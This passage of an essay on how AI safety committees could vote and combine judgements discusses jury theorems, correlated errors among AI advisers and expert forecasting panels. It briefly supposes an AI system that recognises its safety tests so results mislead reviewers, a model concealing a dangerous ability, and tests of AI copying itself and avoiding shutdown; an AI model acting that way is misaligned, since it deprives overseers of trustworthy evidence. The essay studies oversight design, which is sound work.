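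The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an appointed critic can replace a real one. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, people who sincerely disagreed with the majority stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. Listeners can dismiss an appointed critic's arguments as part of the job, and may feel they have considered the other side when they have only heard it. Before the *Challenger* launch, Boisjoly was already a sincere and well-informed dissenter. Appointing a devil's advocate would have added little, but giving Boisjoly a vote might have changed the decision.

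Sincere dissent can also fail if members see it as an attack on the group. Turner and Pratkanis (1994), in *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink*, warn that some earlier remedies for groupthink have pitfalls when members are protecting the group's image. They recommend reducing the pressure to protect that image as well as encouraging intellectual conflict. A chair could reduce this pressure by saying at the start that the committee expects to reverse some of its own verdicts.

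In the invented panel of five, a devil's advocate could have revealed the four warnings only if they already knew them. If member 5 had been given the role, the panel would have heard general doubts about the tests but would not have learned that the engineers had turned the monitoring off. A better method would be to ask all five members, in writing before the meeting, what they know about the model that the others may not.

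## How votes combine: shared errors, vetoes and rival committees

Members who have shared everything they know may still disagree, so a committee needs a rule for combining their opinions into one verdict. The usual argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and the members' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

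For nine members who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9−*k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. This gives 17.2% for five members, 26.7% for six, 26.7% for seven, 15.6% for eight and 4.0% for all nine. The majority is therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single member.

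If each member is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives a correct majority 27% of the time. Adding members lowers that figure, to about 2% for a committee of 99.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Condorcet's result depends heavily on independence. Suppose that in 10% of cases all the members share a blind spot and get the answer wrong, and that in the other 90% each member is independently right 70% of the time, as before. A committee of nine now reaches the right verdict in 81% of cases (0.9 × 90%). A committee of 101 is right in almost exactly 90% of cases, which is the limit for a committee of any size.

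A secret ballot stops committee members from copying each other's votes, but it does not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that people who never influence each other can still err together because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives an example. If we know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, the evidence in court must have been misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, however competent the jurors are.

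Their model fits a committee on frontier AI well. All the members would read the same safety case, based on the same tests. If the AI system recognised those tests, the results would mislead every member. Most members would also have learned the same theories about how neural networks behave, and no past catastrophe has exposed the flaws in those theories.

People who are usually right can still be wrong most of the time about a particular type of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying. A committee reviewing a model that conceals a dangerous ability would face a similar problem. Its members might be right 70% of the time about ordinary systems but only 40% of the time about models like this one. A larger committee would then be more likely to reach the wrong verdict on such a model.

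Shared evidence also limits how certain a committee can be. If a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the evidence is misleading 10% of the time, there is still a 10% chance that the system is dangerous after a thousand competent members have unanimously approved it. A committee that accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of danger could not approve any system on that evidence. A second set of tests, by different people using different methods, would help far more than extra members. If the second set also misled 10% of the time, independently of the first, both would mislead only 1% of the time.

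### Would AI advisers add independent votes?

A committee could also ask several AI models for their opinions, which would cost little. Researchers have tested models from different companies in several ways and found that they make many of the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. To measure how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

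effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For the models, φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual records would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on three such sets of questions. That comparison is rough, because Kohli drew ten answers at a time from the pooled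 human responses rather than following particular people.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. It also found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A developer's previous model would therefore be a poor adviser on its successor.

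The worst case for a safety committee is that every adviser is wrong at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including leading ones from mid-2026. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed the same 17 (5.2%), so no vote among them could have been right on more than 94.8% of the set. The correlations between pairs of models implied that all would fail together on only about 2.3%. Seventeen failures are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that comparing advisers two at a time can make a panel look safer than it is.

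Choosing advisers from different companies helps only a little. If two advisers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two voters each have an error rate of 10%, both err 1% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated and 3.7% of the time when the correlation is 0.3. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this relationship to study 15 models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but these pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the internal activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

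Most of these studies used questions with known answers, unlike a judgement about extinction. The nearest comparison is forecasting. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so newer models may differ.

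AI advisers may be more useful for finding problems than for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. A committee could ask many models for specific flaws in a safety case and have people check each one, because a single correct objection is valuable even if every other model missed it.

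Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that works when nobody knows the right answer. The committee would put a claim and its opposite to each adviser separately, such as "the monitoring software would catch this attack" and "the monitoring software would miss this attack". If two advisers each accept both statements, they must share an error. The check cannot catch advisers who accept the false statement and reject the true one.

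### How many votes should approval take?

A committee can also guard against wrongful approval by requiring more than a simple majority. Suppose nine members vote independently, and each has a 30% chance of approving a dangerous system and a 30% chance of refusing a safe one.

| Votes needed to approve | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal | Highest cost ratio at which this many votes justify approval |
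|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (majority) | 9.9% | 9.9% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 27% | 13 |
| 7 | 0.43% | 54% | 69 |
| 8 | 0.043% | 80% | 377 |
| 9 (unanimity) | 0.002% | 96% | 2,050 |

Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto. It almost eliminates wrongful approvals, but the committee then refuses nearly every safe system.

The best rule depends on how many times worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal. Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the vote. A member is 7/3 times as likely to approve a safe system as a dangerous one, so each vote to approve multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3, and each vote to refuse divides them by 7/3. After *k* votes to approve out of nine, the odds of safety are (7/3)^(2*k* − 9) to 1. The committee should approve if these odds are higher than the ratio of the two harms. If a wrongful approval is 50 times as bad, approval should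 require at least seven votes.

If the ratio is above 2,050, the committee should refuse even when all nine members approve. The ratio could easily be that high. For a system that would save 100,000 lives, as in the earlier medical example, it is 80,000 if a wrongful approval means certain extinction. Nine people who are each wrong 30% of the time cannot provide enough evidence to take that risk. If strong evidence from before the vote had already put the odds of safety at 99 to 1, every figure in the last column would be 99 times higher, and a unanimous vote would justify approval.

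A shared blind spot removes most of the protection that a unanimity rule provides. If all nine members are wrong together in 10% of cases, the rule wrongly approves about 10% of dangerous systems, compared with 0.002% if their errors were independent.

Unanimous approval can be a bad sign. Independent members with these error rates would all approve a safe system only 4% of the time, so when they all agree, a shared mistake is a likely explanation. With even odds before the vote and the same 10% blind spot, an 8–1 vote to approve leaves a 0.3% chance that the system is dangerous, while a 9–0 vote leaves a 73% chance. This example is extreme because it assumes that the blind spot affects every member completely. Kohli's AI judges were still right more often when they were unanimous than when they were split. But a committee whose members usually disagree has good reason to look for a common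 cause when they all agree.

### Voting against one's own evidence

The table assumes that each member votes according to their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed why rational jurors might not vote this way when a conviction has to be unanimous. The same reasoning applies to a committee that needs unanimity to approve a system.

A member whose own evidence suggests danger can change the outcome only if the other eight approve, because a single vote to refuse is enough for the committee to refuse. If all eight do approve, eight pieces of evidence point to safety and one to danger, and the odds that the system is safe are (7/3)^7, or 377 to 1. A member who considers the two errors equally bad should therefore approve, despite their own evidence.

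If everyone reasons this way, the eight approvals no longer show what evidence the other members had, and the argument for going along with them fails. Members with a warning therefore end up approving some of the time. With nine members, the numbers above and both kinds of error treated as equally bad, they would approve about 77% of the time. The committee would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly refuse 48% of safe ones, making both errors more often than under simple majority rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise as the jury grows.

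This objection is weaker for a small committee that takes extinction seriously. A member who thinks a wrongful approval is more than 377 times as bad as a wrongful refusal will not accept odds of 377 to 1, and will vote to refuse after a warning. Even at a ratio of 100, warned members would approve only about 10% of the time, and wrongful approvals would stay near 0.01%. For a committee of 15, the threshold rises from 377 to about 61,000, so larger committees are more exposed to the problem.

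People vote strategically in experiments. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, which used groups of three and six, a large fraction of participants under a unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes better than group verdicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, also found strategic voting, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict.

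Real jurors also talk before they vote, and if they cannot agree, the result is usually a mistrial rather than an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these features to the model and identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity beats every other rule. An AI committee could similarly send a system back for more tests after a split vote. A warned member would then have less reason to go along with the others, because a vote against approval would delay the system rather than permanently block it.

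### Pooling probabilities

Votes discard information, because a member who estimates a 2% risk and one who estimates a 90% risk may both vote to refuse. The committee could instead ask members for probabilities and compare a combined figure with its acceptance threshold, but it would have to choose how to combine them.

Suppose five members estimate the probability of catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The mean is 9.2%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) is 0.7%. With a threshold of 5%, the committee would refuse the system if it used the mean and approve it if it used either of the others. Few people would accept a threshold that high, but the same problem arises at lower ones. If every estimate were a thousand times smaller, the mean would be about 1 in 11,000 and the median 1 in 100,000, so they would still lead to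 opposite decisions at a threshold of 1 in 50,000.

| Rule | Original estimates | If the highest estimate were 90% | If the lowest were one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.2% | 19% | 9.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.07% |

The best argument for the mean is that one of the members may be right. If each of the five is equally likely to have the correct estimate, the probability of catastrophe is the average of their estimates. The mean also accounts for a small chance that the most worried member is right. Someone who gives that member's 40% estimate only a 10% chance of being correct should still put the risk at 4% or more. Ord and colleagues reason the same way about a safety argument that may contain a mistake.

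The mean gives pessimists a lot of power, though. With five members and a threshold of 0.1%, any member can force a refusal by stating a probability above 0.5%, whatever the others think. Every member effectively has a veto, and someone who wants a refusal for other reasons has an incentive to exaggerate.

A single exaggerated estimate hardly affects the median. The median also gives the same result as a majority vote in which each member approves if their own estimate is below the threshold. But it doesn't reflect how worried the minority is. Two of five members could be certain of extinction and the median could still be 1%.

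The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by factors of ten or a hundred, because it treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease symmetrically. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 0.8% here, and has the advantage that members can update on new evidence before or after combining their estimates and get the same answer. But under both rules, a single very low estimate can pull the result down sharply, and a member who writes zero makes the result zero. This is a serious fault on a safety committee, where overconfident reassurance is one of the main dangers.

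All three rules can be badly wrong if members have separate evidence. Suppose five members all start at 10%, and each then finds an independent reason for reassurance that lowers their estimate to 1%. The five reasons combined would justify an estimate below one in a million, but every rule in the table gives 1%. If all five had instead read the same reassuring test, 1% would be correct. The committee therefore needs to know the reasons behind its members' estimates to combine them properly.

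For extinction risks the mean is the safest default, because it is the least likely to hide a serious warning. The committee should also publish the individual estimates and, before deciding anything, find out why one member says 40%.

### Nine committees instead of one

If several companies or countries each have their own committee, and a dangerous system can run as soon as any of them approves it, the chance of a wrong approval rises with the number of committees. Suppose nine committees review the same dangerous system and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%. To keep the overall chance at 10%, each committee's chance of wrongly approving it would have to be about 1.2%.

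Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several people, none of them selfish or biased, each estimate a project's value with random errors, and anyone who finds it worthwhile can start it alone. The decision therefore depends on the most optimistic person. If the project's harm equals the typical size of the errors, one person acting alone has a 16% chance of wrongly starting it, and a group of four has about a 50% chance. As the group grows, the average estimate tends to become more accurate, as in Condorcet's theorem, but the highest estimate becomes more exaggerated.

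One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits became a major pest.

Shared errors weaken the curse, although they do a lot of damage within a single committee. If all nine committees used the same tests and made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one wrongly approved would be only 10%. The real figure would be between 10% and the 61% expected if their errors were independent.

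Vetoes create the reverse problem, because one mistaken committee can block a safe system. If nine committees must all approve a system and each independently refuses 10% of safe ones, at least one will refuse a safe system 61% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example, because any of its five permanent members can block a resolution.

### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should first share their evidence and reasoning. Rival AI developers may be unwilling to do this, and some information about a dangerous model may be dangerous to spread. People also often still disagree after sharing everything.

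Even without communicating, each committee can become more cautious by considering what it would mean if it alone approved. It would then be the most optimistic of the nine, which is a reason to think it has made a mistake. Experienced auction bidders similarly offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is likely to be whoever has overestimated its value most.

Alternatively, the committees can keep their own opinions but agree to follow a common decision. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". They could follow existing laws or hold a majority vote. If nine independent committees each have a 10% error rate, a majority would wrongly approve about 0.09% of the time, compared with a 61% chance that at least one would wrongly approve if each acted alone.

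Choosing who votes is difficult. A vote among everyone capable of running a system would include the frontier developers but exclude people who could have built one and chose not to because they thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that this would tilt the vote towards going ahead. They also suggest that it might be fairer to exclude a developer that wants to vote but intends to ignore a result it dislikes, and that doing so would encourage others to accept the result.

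One objection to applying the curse this widely is that many advances have come from people who defied the majority. Another, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disagreed. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. The case for defying the majority is good for scientific ideas, where others can correct a mistake, but much weaker for running a system that might cause extinction, because the curse is worse when a mistake is irreversible.

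Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, objects that institutions often already control the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. But Armstrong makes an exception for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three. A committee could be less cautious if other safeguards would reliably stop a dangerous system after approval, but nobody has shown this for loss of control over AI.

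Sensible people might also correct for the curse without being told. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reasoning to scientists deciding separately whether to publish a risky paper. Suppose there are 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time. If each followed their impression, at least one would publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. Rational scientists who allow for the others' silence would publish only about 15% of the time when their impression was favourable. The chance of harmful publication would fall to about 43%, which is much lower but still far too high. A majority vote would bring it below 2%.

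The curse is a weaker argument against letting one person halt a system than against letting one person approve it. If 100 technical staff could each halt a training run, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, and each independently had a 1% chance of doing so wrongly, there would be a 63% chance of at least one unnecessary halt. But that would do little harm, because senior staff could end the halt within hours, whereas nobody could reverse an approval that led to extinction. It therefore makes sense to let one person pause a system but require many to agree before it runs.

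## How well expert panels perform when tested

The error rates in these calculations, such as a 30% chance that a member approves a dangerous system, are invented. Real rates would have to come from tests of real panels. Such tests can measure consistency, meaning whether two panels reach the same verdict on the same file, and accuracy, meaning whether the verdict is right.

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days when they gave a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can do this for extinction, because nobody would be left to check, and survival is only weak evidence, as with the colliders. If one panel had put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and another at 20%, surviving until then would favour the lower estimate by only 99.9 to 80, or about 1.25 to 1.

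A panel's accuracy is hard to measure even for ordinary harms. In 2023 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the federal agencies overseeing medical ethics boards had not assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because no validated measures existed. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that a fair comparison would need volunteers in studies that no board had reviewed.

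Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy, and it sets an upper limit on accuracy. When two panels disagree and only one verdict can be right, at least one panel is wrong. If two panels disagree on 23% of files, their average error rate is therefore at least 11.5%. Agreement does not show that panels are right, because they may share an error.

### Ethics boards and flawed studies

In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz published a test of medical ethics boards. They sent the same three research plans to boards at 32 major US universities, and 22 boards reviewed them. Each plan had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. Goldman and Katz knew about the flaws beforehand, so they could measure the boards' accuracy as well as their consistency.

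The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* reports that the boards' judgements varied and that a substantial number approved the flawed designs, though accounts of the paper conflict on the approvals. It is clearer that boards generally objected to the consent forms, but they did not consistently identify the same defects.

The chair of one board replied that judging a study's scientific design was not part of a board's job. If other boards took the same view, some of the inconsistency came from boards answering different questions. AI safety committees could disagree for the same reason if one examined whether a developer's tests were well designed and another looked only at the results.

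*Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a later review of 52 studies, found similar variation. Boards given identical plans sometimes asked for different and even competing changes, and some of their decisions departed from federal guidance.

More review does not always make research safer. A health services study needed approval at 43 clinics for US veterans, and one board rejected it as too risky. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), 76% of the sites wanted at least one resubmission, and staff spent 4,680 hours on the paperwork. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

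### Grant panels that agree with themselves

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses panels of scientists to score applications for research money. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality. The reviewers also gave different scores for the same number of strengths and weaknesses, so the result seemed to depend more on who read an application than on what it proposed.

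That finding probably exaggerates the problem. All 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually, and reviewers will naturally rank almost equally good applications differently. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee demonstrated this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, using 72 applications of varying quality. Across all 72, agreement between reviewers was about 0.4, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). When they kept only the best applications, the estimate sometimes fell to zero.

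In a related paper, *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) divided 42 reviewers among four panels and filmed their meetings. The table gives the level of agreement before and after discussion, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

| | Assigned reviewers, before | Assigned reviewers, after | Whole panel, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
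| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Discussion made scores more similar within each panel but increased the differences between panels. On a scale from 1 (best) to 9, three panels gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion, and 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0 afterwards.

The recordings suggest this happened because each panel worked out its own idea of what the numbers meant. In one meeting, the three reviewers assigned to an application had all settled on a 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that a 4 was "a very high score", and all three changed their scores to 5. Another panel gave the same application a 3. Safety committees could likewise come to use labels such as "low risk" differently, which is a reason to ask for probabilities.

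Replacing unusually harsh or lenient reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and traced only 3.1% of the disagreement to reviewers' stable habits. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Agreement was moderate, averaging between 0.50 and 0.65 depending on the funder. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme* found high agreement among another funder's reviewers, both before and after small groups of experts discussed each proposal.

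Expert panels seem to agree more about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but 33–35% of the time on the top ones. Safety committees might likewise agree on which systems are plainly dangerous and disagree about those near the acceptance threshold.

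Funders can eventually check accuracy too, by looking at the publications each grant produces. The results are mixed. *Does peer review choose the best science?* covered more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that better scores predicted more publications and citations, even after allowing for the applicants' previous work. But *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reanalysed grants scored in the top fifth and found that differences in score within this group predicted little.

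### AI researchers judging AI research

The test closest to a safety committee comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2021 its organisers secretly sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers analysed (23%). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35%.

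One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts, each unanimously. The results were similar in 2014, when two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that public discussion at the time centred on how little the committees agreed about which papers to accept.

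Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, which is closer to what a safety committee does. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one paper. Still, if all the flagged papers deserved attention, each set missed about half of them.

A second committee caught some serious errors. The organisers normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless they found a "fatal flaw". They rejected four papers for that reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

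AI reviewers might be more consistent than human ones. *APRES* (2026) compared AI models' decisions on papers with the NeurIPS results and found that the models disagreed less than the human committees did. But models tend to make the same mistakes, which could explain the lower disagreement even if their judgement is no better.

These studies apply only partly to a safety committee. Grant panels and conferences choose the best submissions for a limited number of places, whereas a safety committee judges one system against a threshold. It would also have more time than the roughly 15 minutes that Pier and colleagues' panels spent on each application. But experts on extinction from AI lack the decades of shared practice that NIH reviewers have. The safest inference is that a committee's verdict could depend heavily on who sits on it, even if its members are unanimous.

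The method of these tests applies to AI safety panels better than their numerical results do. A regulator could give the same safety case to two panels, without telling either about the other, and compare their verdicts. It could also take a safety case for an old model, plant flaws in it, such as a test run on the wrong version, and count how many each panel finds. A panel that missed most of the planted flaws would be a poor choice to look for real ones, though this exercise would not measure how accurately a panel judges the risk of extinction.

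### The extinction tournament

The largest test of how experts estimate existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The rest were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament in a given year, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

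Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It could not wait until 2100 to reward the long-range forecasts, so it also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

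| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" during the tournament. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce good common estimates.

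The experts may not have been typical of their fields, since the institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. The estimates also cover every AI system built this century, so a committee could not use them directly to judge a single model. They still show that a committee's decision could depend on who its members are. If the highest acceptable risk for the whole century were 1%, a panel of typical superforecasters would accept the risk and a panel of typical experts would not.

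### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views about AI. Eleven were worried about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and eleven were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The institute published the findings in 2024 as *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

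Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's estimate was still more than 150 times as high as the sceptics'.

The gap between the two groups' estimates remained after weeks of reading and discussion, so misunderstanding did not explain much of it. The groups also expected broadly similar things to happen in the next few years. They looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring their estimates closer together. The best one was whether an independent tester such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap.

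The groups differed more about the distant future and how the world generally works. The sceptics thought large changes usually take a long time, and wanted strong evidence before accepting a claim as extraordinary as human extinction. The worried group thought building something more intelligent than people was dangerous enough that those who called it safe should bear the burden of proof. A committee also has to decide where to place the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear.

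The gap almost disappeared when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about when and how badly things would go wrong. A sceptic on a committee might approve today's system and still expect to refuse a later one.

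### How their short-range forecasts fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Their topics included renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for models). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

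Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Models' score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Models' score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Models' score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
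| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but that doesn't show their higher estimates of extinction are right, because AI can improve quickly without being likely to kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no clear relationship between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

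Since then, superforecasters have come to expect AI to advance at least as fast as experts expect. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported when its standing panel expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, while members of the public said 2037.

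The panel also forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These forecasts do not show that the two groups now agree about extinction, because the samples differ from those in the 2022 tournament and the questions are about what AI will be able to do. If the adversarial collaboration's explanation of their disagreement is correct, the groups may still disagree about extinction.

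### Why did so few people change their minds?

The tournament's participants may have resisted the pressure to conform that spoils so many discussions. This is plausible because they mostly wrote to each other online over several months and did not have to agree on a verdict. Pier and colleagues' reviewers, who converged quickly, sat in a room with a chair and had to produce a score that day. But resisting conformity is only useful if people still respond to good arguments. We cannot tell from the tournament whether they did, because someone who ignores every argument also resists conformity.

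Participants may also have had too little reason to change their minds. Nobody will pay them for being right about 2100. A reward for predicting other people's answers encourages forecasters to learn what others think, but not to adopt their views. Superforecasters may have been reluctant to give up the habits that had won them their title, and experts may have had careers and friendships tied to their opinions. Better incentives might have narrowed the gap somewhat, but participants in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks on this one disagreement, explicitly trying to understand it, and still moved very little. The institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most.

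The third explanation, that the evidence is too weak to change anyone's estimate much, fits the results best. Neither group could name an event before 2030 that would settle much of the argument. With such weak evidence, people's estimates depend mainly on their starting assumptions, which can differ widely among reasonable people, and more months of discussion would not change that. A committee whose members agreed on the probability of extinction would therefore have to explain what had persuaded them, because their agreement might come only from having spent time together.

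New kinds of evidence could have more effect. In a pilot with the same institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict how AI would affect society if models got various hypothetical results on tests of AI research ability. A committee could ask its members similar questions before the results arrive. If a member says no result would change their estimate, the committee learns that further testing will not settle that member's vote. If several members say a particular result would raise their estimate above the threshold, the developer knows which test to run.

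### Giving more weight to experts with a good record

A committee could give more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well, instead of waiting for all the experts to agree. The best-known way to do this is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed for risk analysis. Studies have applied it to subjects including volcanoes, nuclear accidents and melting ice sheets.

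Each expert answers the questions that matter and a set of test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, but the experts do not. For every quantity, an expert gives three values, which they judge to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

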